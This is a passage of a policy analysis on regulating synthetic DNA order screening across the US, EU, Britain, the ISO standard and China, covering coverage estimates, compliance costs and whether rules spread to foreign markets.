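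Companies also gain little from screening. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy that staff of the funder Sentinel Bio wrote for the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, notes that no one is known to have built a bioweapon from synthetic DNA. If someone did, investigators without good records would struggle to identify the manufacturer. A provider thinking only of its own profits would therefore have little reason to pay for screening. A mandate makes its competitors pay too, at least in the American market.

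The companies have other motives. Anemone Franz of the American Enterprise Institute argues in the Washington Examiner that providers want to prevent any misuse that could lead to much harsher regulation. Some signatories sell screening services and would gain customers. A large provider that already employs reviewers would also have less to do to comply than a newcomer.

Free-riding hasn't ruined the companies that screen, however. They have paid for screening since 2009, and Franz reports that the American companies that lead on security also have the largest market shares. If skipping the checks were a decisive advantage, some cheaper rival should have overtaken them by now. Customers may value other things more, or the cost may be modest. Either explanation weakens the providers' complaint a little, and weakens the competition argument more, because that argument depends on screening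 costs being large enough to send customers elsewhere.

### The case against a mandate

Few opponents of mandatory screening have argued against it under their own names. Improve the News' *AI CEOs Back DNA Rules to Limit AI-Aided Bioweapons Risk*, a digest that summarizes opposing views of the news, gives the critics' position without naming any of them. In its summary, critics argue that existing safeguards already cover most of the real risk and that paperwork won't stop a determined attacker. They also argue that the largest AI companies are trying to lock in compliance costs that will crush smaller competitors, and that the biotechnology market will become less competitive.

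The claim about AI companies is hard to believe as stated, because these bills regulate companies that sell DNA and synthesizers and would give OpenAI no advantage over a smaller AI developer. AI companies may have a different interest, since a reliable check on DNA orders would take some pressure off the safeguards on their own models, but that isn't a reason to oppose the check.

The worry about small DNA companies, which Mehta and Hopkins share, deserves more attention. Large providers can comply more easily, so a badly written rule could protect them from competition. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), replies that the market is fragmented, that cheap screening tools exist, and that regulators can tailor the requirements to different kinds of business. It adds that companies serving federally funded researchers already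 had to screen under the May 2025 executive order. That claim was optimistic in February 2026, when no replacement framework existed, but NSTM-6 has made it more accurate.

The availability of cheap tools is the best of these replies, but even free software solves only the easy half of the problem, because verifying customers still takes staff time. A fragmented market offers little reassurance, since it contains more small companies that a costly rule could hurt. S. 3741 has no exemption for small providers, and its maximum penalty is the same for a company with ten employees as for one with thousands. The European Union's proposal, by contrast, would scale its largest fines to revenue. Mehta and Hopkins recommend building up independent screening services that small providers can hire, but warn that requiring everyone to use one too early could constrict the market.

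Some members of Congress prefer no mandate. The Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act, H.R. 3029, would have NIST develop voluntary standards with a consortium of companies, universities and non-profits. In its summary, the House Science Committee promises stronger biosecurity "without regulation". This bill has got further than the mandatory bills. BillTrack50's *Nucleic Acid Standards for Biosecurity Act* (2025), a tracking page, records that it passed from the House to the Senate on 21 July 2026. Two months later, a House Science subcommittee held a hearing titled *Balancing Biotechnology Innovation and Biosecurity: Securing U.S. Leadership in a Global Race*.

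Voluntary standards are useful because a regulator can't enforce a standard that nobody has written. But on their own they don't reduce free-riding, because a provider that ignores the NIST standard would save as much money as one that ignores the industry's protocol today.

### Lists that age

A law could also lock in a screening method that stops working. Mehta and Hopkins warn that AI tools which redesign sequences to evade screening could quickly make list-based policies obsolete. Franz reports in the Washington Examiner that researchers led by Microsoft found that protein design tools could produce variants of dangerous proteins that the screening software missed. The developers updated the software, and in later tests it caught about 97 percent of the problematic sequences. IFP adds that in laboratory tests, a few harmless proteins redesigned in the same way didn't reliably keep their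 function, so evading the software doesn't guarantee a working toxin. IFP expects AI to reduce that margin of safety.

S. 3741 deals with this better than a fixed list would. Commerce could add sequences provisionally through a fast procedure, which might include software that scans the scientific literature. The public could also propose additions. NIST would develop models that predict what a sequence does, so that screeners could look for dangerous functions as well as known sequences. The sponsors call screening a "stopgap" while the government works out a broader strategy.

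A statutory duty is still harder to remove than guidance. Monrad and colleagues accept that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, and say they would then give lower priority to measures they have long championed. A private funder can make that change at its next meeting, but Congress would have to pass another law, and by then auditors and screening companies would have a stake in keeping the old one. The review every two years would let Commerce change how providers screen, but not drop screening altogether. The difficulty of repeal is acceptable if screening remains useful for another decade, and advocates have to argue that it will.

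### How much of the world one country can cover

According to Mehta and Hopkins, American buyers make 30 to 40 percent of the world's purchases of synthetic DNA. They think an American rule could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of global orders, because foreign providers that want American customers would have to comply too.

The gap between those figures depends on what foreign providers do with their other customers. Let *u* be the share of the world's orders that come from the United States. Let *s* be the share of the remaining orders that go to companies which, because of the American rule, screen everyone. Coverage is then *u* + (1 − *u*) × *s*. If the United States buys 35 percent and such companies carry a quarter of the rest, coverage is 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.25, or about 51 percent. The result is more sensitive to *s* than to any plausible disagreement about *u*:

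| US share of orders | No other orders screened | A quarter of the rest | Half of the rest | Three quarters of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 48% | 65% | 83% |
| 35% | 35% | 51% | 68% | 84% |
| 40% | 40% | 55% | 70% | 85% |

The American share of the global market is uncertain. Franz, in the Washington Examiner, puts it at 55 percent and values the American market at $1.60 billion in 2024. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) cites a global market of $5.95 billion in 2026, growing by about 19 percent a year. At that rate, the global market would have been about $4.2 billion in 2024, and Franz's $1.60 billion would be 38 percent of it. The 38 percent figure combines estimates from different sources and shouldn't be given much weight, but it is within the range that Mehta and Hopkins give.

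The 51 percent is the share of orders that would be screened, but the benefit of the law is the increase over today's share, and many large providers already screen voluntarily. The market figures also measure money, so a pharmaceutical company's order for thousands of genes counts for far more than a single small order, even though the small order may be the more worrying one.

### Whether a seller would run two systems

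*s* may be large because it's simpler to treat all customers alike. Once a provider has installed software to check American orders, checking the rest costs very little, and sorting orders by destination would be extra work. Providers might also be uncomfortable switching off software that can recognize part of a dangerous virus for buyers in certain countries.

Unlike sequence checks, customer screening takes staff time for each new customer. A provider in a country with no rule of its own could check the sequences in every order but verify only its American customers, or it could set up a separate subsidiary for American sales. A provider that competes mainly on price would be tempted to do either, so an American rule might spread sequence checks abroad quite widely but customer checks much less.

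Limited evidence suggests that foreign providers respond to American requirements. IFP reports that at least one German provider began using a premium screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants, so a funding condition alone was enough to change its behaviour. This is only one company, and IFP doesn't report whether the provider uses the new tool for every order.

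S. 3741 requires a covered company to have screening protocols and doesn't limit these to American orders, so Commerce might write regulations covering everything the company sells. However, American courts generally presume that a law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise, so a foreign provider could object. An auditor who placed test orders from an address in Ohio also wouldn't learn how the company treats customers in other countries. NTI's proposal to mention foreign customers explicitly would partly resolve these problems.

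A market-access rule would also put American companies at a disadvantage abroad if they had to screen all their customers while foreign competitors screened only their American ones. The companies would compete on equal terms in the United States, but in Brazil, for example, only the American provider would have to verify its customers. This is the strongest competition argument against such a rule. How much it matters depends on how many sales American providers make abroad and how many of those customers would switch to avoid a check. The long record of voluntary screening suggests that not many would, but nobody has tested this with a mandatory rule.

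### Orders the rule cannot reach

Like NSTM-6, a market-access rule can't apply when a foreign laboratory buys from a provider with no American customers. A provider with only a few American customers could stop selling to them to avoid the rule.

S. 3741 would only partly control foreign companies' access to the American market. People who receive federal funds could buy only from compliant companies, but the bill doesn't forbid privately funded Americans to order from other companies or instruct customs officers to stop the parcels. The government would have to sue the seller, and a fine of $750,000 is difficult to collect from a company with no office or assets in the United States. Large foreign providers with American subsidiaries would probably comply, but the small, obscure ones that most worry biosecurity specialists would be the least exposed to enforcement. IFP suggests using import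 controls to extend national rules beyond borders, and a merged bill could add them.

Short strands are harder to cover than genes. IFP estimates that up to five times as many companies make them as make gene-length DNA, so more companies have to comply before the rule is very effective. Someone who already has a live pathogen doesn't need to order its genome, and IFP considers live pathogens about as important to control as synthetic DNA.

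### Sixty-nine companies, or 80 percent of capacity

Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of more than 700 known providers, about 10 percent, have publicly identifiable screening. Yet people in the field often say that companies with about 80 percent of the world's capacity screen their orders.

The first number comes from a map compiled by IBBIS, the Geneva non-profit. As of December 2025, according to Big Think, the map had 69 companies that definitely screened, 16 that definitely did not, and more than 600 whose practices were unknown, so it doesn't show that 90 percent of providers fail to screen. Some of the unknown companies probably screen and don't advertise it. Most probably don't screen, or do it badly, since a company that has paid for screening has some reason to mention it.

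The second number dates from 2009, when the industry consortium's five founders claimed about 80 percent of gene synthesis capacity. The consortium has since grown to 40 members from 10 countries, according to *Protecting DNA Data Storage* (Diggans, 2025), but the rest of the industry has grown too, and Franz now credits the consortium only with "a majority" of capacity. The figure also covers only gene synthesis. IFP counts roughly 200 gene synthesis providers in the world, so a map with more than 700 companies must include many that make only shorter strands or other products.

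Both numbers could be true even if they described the same market. If 69 companies out of 700 held 80 percent of the capacity, they would be on average about 37 times as large as the others, which isn't absurd for an industry with a few very large manufacturers. With a share that large, an ordinary scientist's next order will probably go through screening, but an attacker would care more about the hundreds of small companies.

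Companies that say they screen don't always do it well. In a published audit, most of the providers tested, including most of the consortium members, supplied material they should have stopped.

### How much protection partial coverage buys

Unlike free-riding, which is a problem with sellers, regulatory arbitrage is a problem with buyers. Zakaria and colleagues think it sets the level of protection for everyone, because an attacker can look for the least strict combination of rules available anywhere. If they are right, a law that covers half the world's orders might achieve very little.

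IFP rejects this weakest-link view. It worked with the biosecurity specialist Rocco Casagrande on a model in which an attacker chooses a provider and tries to place an order. If the order fails, the attacker may be reported and may try again. Raising the share of providers that screen from 10 to 20 percent made almost no difference, but the benefit rose quickly once more than 50 to 60 percent screened. IFP chose 80 percent as its target.

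A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the curve bends. Suppose the attacker picks providers at random, providers that screen catch nine bad orders in ten, and the attacker is arrested or gives up after half of all refusals. If *p* is the chance that a single order gets through and *q* is the chance that a refusal stops the attacker, the attacker eventually succeeds with probability *p* / (1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). That probability is about 90 percent when 20 percent of providers screen, 71 percent when half do, and 44 percent when 80 percent do. Each additional provider that screens lowers the chance of success on the first order and on every retry.

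This assumes that the attacker can't tell which providers screen orders. If it's easy to find one that doesn't, the attacker succeeds almost every time at any coverage below 100 percent. IFP accepts this, so strategic ambiguity is one of its goals. It compares this to LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police find stolen cars. Fewer than 2 percent of cars had one, but car theft fell sharply in cities that introduced it because thieves couldn't tell which cars did.

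The analogy is only partly convincing. A car thief steals repeatedly, so even a small risk each time adds up, but someone seeking a pathogen may need to succeed only once. Thieves also couldn't see the transmitters, whereas dozens of DNA companies announce that they screen. The two bills' national mandate does better in this respect than NSTM-6's list of approved suppliers, because an attacker has to assume that any company in the country might be checking.

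IFP's percentages count companies, while the 51 percent calculated above counts orders, so IFP's curve can't be used directly to estimate the effect of an American law. About 25 percent of gene synthesis providers are in the United States. For an American rule to reach 80 percent of companies worldwide, nearly three quarters of the foreign ones would have to start screening every customer in response, which seems unlikely. The United States, China and the European Union together have about 70 percent of providers, so similar rules in all three would come close to 80 percent even with little market pressure.

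### Countries without rules, and rules without a say

Many of the remaining countries have no screening rules, but there is little sign that they are going without them to attract business. Zakaria and colleagues find that the usual reasons are cost, unclear regulation, and governments that have never taken up the subject. In IBBIS interviews across 15 African countries, researchers reported that their providers did little or no screening, largely because few of the countries had clear rules on DNA synthesis. A small provider without a biosecurity specialist may face several overlapping foreign frameworks and not know where to start.

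This bears on the competition argument because a country that hasn't yet written a rule isn't exploiting the restraint of others, and it might adopt one if doing so were cheap and simple. Zakaria and colleagues propose starting with a basic sequence check, confirmation of the customer's email, affiliation and delivery address, and a record of orders, then adding harder tasks later. They worry that guidance written for the most advanced providers will set the entry requirement so high that companies elsewhere will give up on screening. A strict American law could lead a provider with few American customers to do the same.

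S. 3741 also raises a question of fairness, because foreign governments would have no vote on a rule that their companies had to follow. The Secretary of Commerce would decide what counts as a sequence of concern after consulting federal agencies, industry experts and academics, and American officials could change the rule every two years. The bill doesn't exclude foreign experts, and a company in Nairobi or Shenzhen could presumably comment. No Chinese synthesis company signed the June letter.

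Advocates can fairly reply that every country sets conditions for selling to its own residents, and that a provider can decline to sell there. This is a good answer for American orders but much less persuasive for the orders a provider ships to other countries, which raise coverage from 35 percent to about half. Mehta and Hopkins also see a commercial opportunity, because nearly all independent screening services are American. They want the government to help these companies sell abroad, much as strict drug regulation helped American testing companies. Foreign governments may be less keen to have an American company check their scientists' orders. IBBIS developed its free screening software with experts from four continents and hosts it in Switzerland so that nobody would associate it with a single country's system.

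## Europe, Britain and the negotiated international standard

The European Union may have a binding screening law before the United States does, and American companies that sell DNA in Europe would then have to follow it whatever Congress decides. The European Commission's proposed *European Biotech Act* (2025) is a long regulation on health biotechnology with a few pages on preventing misuse. Its main purpose is to help European firms catch up with American and Chinese ones, so someone who believed the competition argument would not expect it to include a new safeguard.

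### What sellers in Europe would have to check

The proposal would restrict "biotechnology products of concern", listed in an annex that the Commission could amend as risks change. The Commission gives the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens as an example. Sellers could supply a listed product only to someone with a legitimate need for it. Before a sale, they would ask the customer for proof of identity, the name of their institution, evidence that it is genuine, and the intended use. They would have to refuse a suspicious order and report it within 24 hours to a national contact point with links to the police.

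These duties cover anyone who supplies listed products on the EU market, including through online marketplaces, so this is a market-access rule like the one in S. 3741, the US Senate bill. NSTM-6 and S. 3741 deal with purchases and sales, but the EU duties also cover products that are given away, so a university laboratory that sends a listed piece of DNA to colleagues at another university would have to check those colleagues.

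The European rule looks lighter than the American one for ordinary orders. NSTM-6 has suppliers verify every customer's identity, whereas the European check applies only to listed products. A student ordering a gene for an industrial enzyme wouldn't have to prove anything. A vaccine researcher ordering part of a regulated virus would have to pass the check, but the seller could then skip it on similar orders for five years. Sellers would still need to compare every sequence with the list to know which orders were for listed products.

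Benchtop synthesizers would need a built-in screening mechanism, and manufacturers could not store the database of dangerous sequences on the machine in a form that users could extract. The rule would apply to any machine supplied in the EU, so it seems to cover second-hand sales but not machines already in laboratories.

Each member state would appoint an inspection authority with the power to visit companies, demand records and make test purchases. Member states would also have to audit sellers according to risk. Fines could reach 5 percent of a company's annual worldwide turnover, or $20 million for a company with a turnover of $400 million. The Senate bill, S. 3741, caps damages against a company at $750,000, so the maximum penalty would be lower in Europe only for companies with a turnover below $15 million.

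But 5 percent is a ceiling, and each country would write its own penalties. A provider could face strict inspections in one member state and hardly any in the next, which would recreate inside the EU the problem the law is supposed to solve. The Commission could request information and run training exercises, but to do more it would have to take a negligent government to court, which is slow.

The proposal regulates AI more lightly. It would set up an advisory group of up to 25 experts to monitor AI models used in biology. If the group suspected that a model posed a systemic risk, it could alert the Commission and the member states, which would have to take "appropriate measures". This part of the law would not require developers to get permission before releasing biological models.

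### A safeguard inside a competitiveness law

The European Commission reconciles competitiveness with biosecurity by treating uneven screening as a competitive problem. It argues that divergent or missing national rules raise compliance costs, deny companies a level playing field and weaken prevention. Under a single rule, providers in different countries would all have the same set of requirements to learn. The Commission lists biosecurity safeguards alongside faster approvals and better use of data on its web page about the act, and calls all these objectives "interconnected".

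The argument that the act would reduce compliance costs is weaker than it looks. Kato and colleagues describe European rules on synthesis as fragmented, with no mandatory framework across the EU. A single rule saves money for a company that already has to follow several, but the act adds a cost in countries that have no rule. It saves money mainly in comparison with a future in which member states each pass their own laws.

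The level playing field is the better argument, and American DNA companies make the same one to Congress. It works inside the EU. In other markets a European provider could be at the same disadvantage as an American one under S. 3741, because the proposal also restricts listed products to customers with a legitimate need when they live outside the EU. (How much checking an export order would require is unclear, since the article on verification refers to companies supplying the EU market.)

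The Commission's figures on why Europe is behind are more useful for the competition argument than anything it writes about screening. Between 2015 and June 2025, investors put about €219 billion of venture capital into health biotechnology in the United States and €25 billion in the EU. Over six years, 66 of the 67 European biotechnology companies that went public listed outside the EU. European authorities take 113 days on average to decide on a multinational clinical trial, while most competing regions decide within 60. Europe's share of the world's commercial trials fell from 22 percent to 12 percent between 2013 and 2023, while China's rose from 5 to 18 percent.

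None of these problems comes from checking DNA orders. *European biotech act* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), a note from the European Parliament's research service, also places the difficulties in clinical development, regulation and manufacturing capacity. If the act takes weeks off the approval of a clinical trial and adds a check that most customers never notice, European biotechnology should benefit overall. A government that worries about the burden of a safeguard can remove a larger and less useful burden at the same time.

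The European Commission proposed the Biotech Act without the full impact assessment that normally precedes a proposal of this size, citing "political urgency", according to *EU Biotech Act Unveiled* (2025), a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The Commission published its supporting analysis on 26 May 2026, five months after the proposal (ESWI, *EU Ministers agree negotiating position on Biotech Act I directive*, 2026). Researchers at RAND have separately compared the costs and benefits of the EU's options for screening.

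### The wait in Brussels, and a stalled bill in Wellington

The Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, must both agree to the act and have an equal say in it, according to the European Parliament's summary, *European Biotech Act* (2025). On 16 June 2026 health ministers agreed on their position on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and the processing of organs, but held only a first policy debate on the act itself, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive and opens discussions on regulation*. In the Parliament, the health and industry committees share the lead. Members have proposed many changes to the committees' draft report, and one instalment of these, the European Parliament's *Amendments 603*, ends at number 857. Mehta and Hopkins expect adoption in 2027.

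EU Reporter expects political battles over the act's plan to extend intellectual property incentives for a small number of health products. The screening rules don't seem to be in dispute, which helps their chances, but they can't become law until legislators have settled everything else in the act.

New Zealand's Gene Technology Bill would have the government approve and oversee DNA providers, make non-compliance an offence, and allow regulations on sequence checks, customer checks and benchtop machines. But the bill is mainly a reform of the country's rules on genetic modification, and it stalled because of a domestic argument over that reform. By March 2026, talks between the coalition parties had failed to rescue it. Mehta and Hopkins think New Zealand took up screening before most of the world, despite its small market, because its officials belong to an informal network with their counterparts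 in Britain, the EU and the United States. They don't mention fear of losing business to laxer countries.

### Britain has guidance and is thinking about a law

Britain's screening rules are voluntary. *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024), published by DSIT, then the technology department, asks providers to check every order of 50 nucleotides or more. It also asks them to collect each customer's name, address and purpose, plus at least one further piece of evidence, such as a publication record or the name of a biosafety officer. Under the guidance, providers should ask customers to update these details every 18 months, and should send unresolved concerns to an address at the Metropolitan Police.

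The guidance supplements laws that bind customers but not providers. Anyone who wants to keep or use harmful DNA from a pathogen listed in Britain's 2001 anti-terrorism act must first notify the Home Office, and an offence under that part of the act can lead to five years in prison. DSIT tells providers to ask for proof that the customer has notified the Home Office, but no screening law requires them to ask.

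NSTM-6, the American policy, covers only new benchtop synthesizers. In the British guidance, DSIT asks manufacturers whose machines run on proprietary chemicals to check everyone who buys those chemicals, including people who bought the machine before the guidance existed. Old synthesizers are useless without supplies, so this could reach much of the stock of existing machines without anyone having to find them.

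The UK government has not yet decided whether to turn any of this into law. According to its July progress report, *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), it aims over the following twelve months to "determine if" the screening guidance should become statutory, and to scope options for legislation "as soon as parliamentary time allows". It had also surveyed how many organizations follow the guidance, and planned to use the results to update it.

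The language became a little firmer in August. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026), a Bloomberg story, cited people familiar with the matter as saying that ministers were considering new biological weapons legislation. One option was to amend existing laws to require suppliers to verify that their customers are legitimate and report warning signs. A spokesperson pointed out that Britain had been the second country to publish screening guidance and added that "we are not standing still". By then Andy Burnham had replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister and disbanded the technology department, so the team responsible for the guidance was presumably adjusting to a new department.

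In October the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) set out plans for a non-profit laboratory that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and speed up vaccines and treatments. The government is putting in £100 million, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million, largely in computing, model credits and access to their models. The announcement contains no plan for a screening law. Better defences are worth having whether or not DNA orders are screened, but they help after a pathogen has started to spread.

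Britain's hesitation seems to come from a worry about effectiveness rather than from the usual competition argument. The Star objects that a British law can achieve only so much unless other large centres of gene synthesis act too. The obvious response is to coordinate, and British officials held a technical exchange with the EU on screening during the year to July 2026. A British provider with customers in France would have to meet the EU's rule anyway, so a similar British law would cost it little extra, while one with its own list and forms would cost more.

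### An international standard that nobody has to follow

Zakaria and colleagues describe ISO 20688-2:2024 as the first globally negotiated technical standard for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a Geneva-based federation of national standards bodies. Its biotechnology committee, TC 276, produced the standard through ISO's usual process, in which national bodies nominate experts, the experts debate drafts until they broadly agree, and the national bodies vote, with one vote per country.

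The second part of the standard, which covers gene fragments, genes and whole genomes, sets out the familiar checks on customers and on sequences of 50 base pairs or more. The first part covers production and quality control for strands of up to about 250 bases. The short strands that increasingly worry biosecurity specialists therefore fall largely under the first part, which was written to govern manufacturing rather than screening.

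ISO has no inspectors and can't fine anyone, so a provider adopts the standard because it wants to, because a customer insists, or because a government refers to it in a law or a contract. Mehta and Hopkins think the standard's main value is in certification. If several governments accepted the same certificate, a provider could sell in all their markets after one audit. For this reason, they recommend basing American purchasing rules on the ISO text. DSIT "welcomes" the standard but doesn't require it.

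Because governments can write such standards into law, some Americans worry about who drafts them. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology's *Protect Biotechnology with U.S. Allies and Partners* reports that China sits on 200 more ISO technical committees than the United States, whose participation has been flat for two decades. The commission fears that if China dominates these discussions, American industry and national security will suffer. It wants the State Department and NIST to send larger and better-prepared delegations.

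The figure covers all of ISO, most of which has nothing to do with biology, and a seat on a committee does not give a country control of it. The United States looks well placed in biotechnology. NIST chairs the American advisory group to TC 276, and Mehta and Hopkins think this puts it in a good position to shape the standard from within. Chinese participation is also partly a benefit for screening. A Chinese company is more likely to follow a text that Chinese experts helped to write, and a standard that only America's allies followed would leave out many of the suppliers it is most important to reach. The commission's worry makes more sense for standards that favour one country's products than for a standard on refusing dangerous orders.

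Providers also need software to apply a standard. IBBIS offers a free screening tool, the Common Mechanism, which it hosts in Switzerland for neutrality. A small provider unsure which national framework to follow can at least use it to start checking sequences.

The Common Mechanism's neutrality has limits. A provider that wants federally funded American customers will need a screener that NIST has verified, so the Common Mechanism, wherever it is hosted, would presumably have to pass an American test to be useful to that provider.

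### The same gene ordered from Manchester and Boston

Differences in screening length thresholds matter less than they did. Under the first stage of the 2024 US framework, providers screened stretches of 200 nucleotides, so a 120-nucleotide strand that called for a check in Britain needed none in America. Britain, ISO and NSTM-6 have since settled on 50 nucleotides, though the lists of dangerous organisms still differ.

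HIV, which many laboratories work on, is an example of how British and American lists differ. Britain's official list of hazardous biological agents places it in hazard group 3, and DSIT counts genes from that group as sequences of concern if they are known to contribute to disease. HIV is not on the American list of select agents, the pathogens under the tightest federal control, and the first stage of the 2024 framework relied on such lists.

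Suppose vaccine researchers in Manchester and Boston order the same HIV gene from the same provider. For the Manchester order, the provider should tell the customer that the order contains a sequence of concern, keep a record and follow up to confirm that the order is legitimate. If the researcher can't be reached, the order waits. Under the American rules of 2025, the provider could have shipped the Boston order straight away. What happens to it under NSTM-6 depends on the list NIST maintains.

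The provider can either apply the stricter list to everyone or keep separate rules for each country. As a hypothetical example, suppose an expert review costs $40, and maintaining a second set of rules costs $30,000 a year in software, legal advice and staff time. A small provider with 300 extra flagged orders a year would pay $12,000 to review them all, so applying the stricter list to everyone would be cheaper. A large provider with 3,000 would pay $120,000, so it would save money by keeping separate rules. The two options would cost the same at 750 extra flagged orders a year.

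If the real figures are anything like this, the companies that handle most of the world's DNA have the most reason to sort customers by country, which makes a strict rule in one market less likely to spread to the others by itself. The calculation also leaves out lost sales. A Boston customer who has to wait for a review that American rules don't require may try another company.

Lists are only one of the differences:

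| | US funding policy (NSTM-6) | EU proposal | British guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is bound | Buyers with federal research money | Anyone supplying listed products in the EU | Nobody |
| Who controls the list | NIST | European Commission | British regulators, through existing pathogen lists |
| Whose identity the seller checks | Every customer's | Buyers of listed products | Every customer's |
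| Where worrying orders go | Federal authorities such as the FBI | A national contact point, within 24 hours | Metropolitan Police |

A provider can deal with most of these differences by following the strictest version of each rule, but record retention is harder. NSTM-6 requires suppliers to keep records for eight years, and the EU proposal requires three. European data protection law also bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it. A German provider that keeps a customer's passport details for eight years because of a US rule might have to justify that to a regulator at home.

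### One market, several markets or a committee

A government with a large market can set rules without waiting for other countries to agree, and those rules can spread abroad. Companies around the world adopt EU rules to keep their European customers, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in 2012. Mehta and Hopkins, who cite Bradford, expect American screening rules to spread in the same way. The disadvantage is that everyone else depends on one country's politics. The United States left its own framework unsettled for a year and a half, and any foreign company that had spent money complying with it had nobody to complain to.

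When several large markets legislate in parallel, the competition argument is much weaker because the rival faces a comparable burden. The United States and the EU may reach this point within a couple of years. This requires no treaty, and if one government weakens its rule, the others' rules remain. The drawback is that the HIV problem recurs for every pair of lists. Kato and colleagues accept some of this drawback. They want a shared baseline of sequence checks, customer checks, records and a procedure for suspicious orders, but don't think countries need identical regulations. They also want training and shared screening tools for poorer countries, whose scientists might otherwise lose access.

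Negotiation gives more countries a say, but it is slow and can fail. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology cites the example of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control group that works by consensus and includes Russia. The group has made only minor updates to its lists in recent years. ISO votes, so no single country has a veto, but its standards are voluntary. It normally reviews them about every five years, which is a long time when AI tools keep producing new ways to disguise a sequence.

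The more promising arrangement is for each government to pass its own binding law and take the technical requirements from ISO. Mehta and Hopkins propose something like this, with trade agreements under which countries would recognize one another's certificates. This approach would remove much of the duplicated auditing and leave each government responsible for enforcement.

An international standard would do less to reconcile national lists. Britain's list comes from four separate sets of domestic rules on terrorism, animal disease, workplace safety and exports, and no government is likely to let an international committee rewrite such rules. The HIV gene would still be flagged in Manchester. Mutual recognition also requires governments to trust each other's auditors. Britain and the EU could probably manage that, but it is much harder to imagine the US government accepting a certificate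 from an auditor in Shenzhen.

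## China: large suppliers, voluntary screening and the case for parallel action

China has no national rule requiring companies to screen DNA orders, although some of its largest companies do so voluntarily. The competition argument is usually about China, so its strength depends partly on what Chinese law requires and what Chinese companies do by choice.

### What Chinese law requires

China's Biosecurity Law of 2020 covers infectious disease, laboratories, biotechnology research, invasive species and bioterrorism. According to a March 2026 report from the Asia Centre for Health Security in Singapore, it defines biosecurity partly as the stable and healthy development of biotechnology, so promoting the industry and controlling its risks fall under the same law. The National Security Commission, which the president heads, sets the strategy. The ministries for health, science, agriculture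 and public security do most of the work, and their responsibilities can overlap.

Article 63 comes closest to covering DNA orders. It requires government departments and military bodies to strengthen monitoring when anyone imports, exports, obtains, makes or transfers organisms, toxins, equipment or technology that could serve bioterrorism or biological weapons. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, officials could plausibly read parts of the law as calling for screening. That reading seems hard to support without further rules, because Article 63 gives the duty to the state and not to companies that sell genes.

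In *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening*, a Chinese-language review from Tianjin University, Wang, Sun and Zhang (2025) find a better basis for screening elsewhere in the law. Organizations that do biotechnology research are responsible for its safety and must identify risks, and the state must be able to trace important equipment and certain biological agents. Screening would help both the organizations and the state meet these duties. But Wang, Sun and Zhang also write that no national law expressly requires DNA providers or synthesizer manufacturers to screen. ChinaTalk reported in late summer 2026 that China still had no mandatory national screening regime.

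China has been slow to issue more detailed rules. The science ministry published draft regulations on the safety of biotechnology research for public comment in March 2019. Seven years later, the Asia Centre for Health Security lists these regulations among China's main biosecurity rules but still cites only the draft.

China controls exports of synthetic DNA more strictly than domestic sales. Alexanian, Berman and colleagues reviewed the laws of countries that have DNA synthesis companies in *The Biological Weapons Convention in the Age of Synthetic Nucleic Acids*. China's export controls cover genetic elements with sequences linked to listed microorganisms' ability to cause disease, but its domestic list doesn't expressly include synthetic nucleic acids. A company in Nanjing that sends part of a listed virus to Jakarta therefore has to consider export controls, while the same DNA could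 go to a customer in Shanghai without an equivalent check. Australia, India, Japan and South Korea have much the same gap, so China isn't unusually permissive in this respect.

### Strict abroad and relaxed at home

Chinese companies have taken part in voluntary screening from the start. GenScript was one of the five founders of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009, and BGI Bio-Solutions, from the genomics group BGI, joined in 2017. Chinese companies and experts have also worked with IBBIS, the Geneva non-profit. But the consortium depends on membership fees and goodwill, and ChinaTalk points out that it can't audit anyone, impose penalties or compel companies outside it to screen.

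*Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology* (Zhang, 2025) gives a less favourable picture of the industry as a whole. In it, Weiwen Zhang, who co-wrote the Tianjin review, presented the results of a survey of Chinese DNA companies that ended in March 2025. The companies used different software and different thresholds. Some checked stretches of 50 nucleotides and others only stretches of 200. They kept their databases of dangerous sequences locally and updated them monthly or even once a year. They had too little access to expert judgement. They also did not screen in real time, which is a problem because a typical order takes one day to make.

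The survey also found that companies applied low standards to domestic orders and high ones to international orders. Export controls and the expectations of foreign customers may explain some of this. Whatever the reason, a foreign provider covered by S. 3741, the US Senate bill, might well use one system for American orders and another for the rest, since Chinese companies already do something similar. Even if an American rule worked perfectly for genes shipped to the United States, it could leave the screening of orders within China unchanged.

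Zhang's finding is mildly reassuring about competition, because American and Chinese companies compete mostly for customers outside China, and Chinese companies check those customers more carefully. A Chinese company's international standard may still be looser than a good American one, but the finding doesn't fit the idea that American providers screen while their Chinese competitors ship anything to anyone.

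ChinaTalk suggests that customer checks, the expensive part of screening, should be easier in China because the state already verifies the identity of most of the population. Identity may be easier to confirm there, but Zhang complains that companies rely too heavily on who the customer is when deciding whether to fill an order. A provider can confirm that a graduate student is a real person at a real university and still not know why she wants part of a virus.

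### A third of the companies and an eighth of the market

ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 percent. IFP, which counts only the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, puts it at 33 percent, or about 66 companies. Zhang's survey values the 2023 DNA synthesis market at 0.9 billion yuan in China and 7.16 billion yuan worldwide, which makes China's share by value much smaller, at about 13 percent.

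One reason for the difference is that a count of companies gives a firm with ten employees the same weight as a multinational. If the two sources described the same market, the average Chinese provider would sell about 30 percent as much as the average provider elsewhere (13/33 divided by 87/67).

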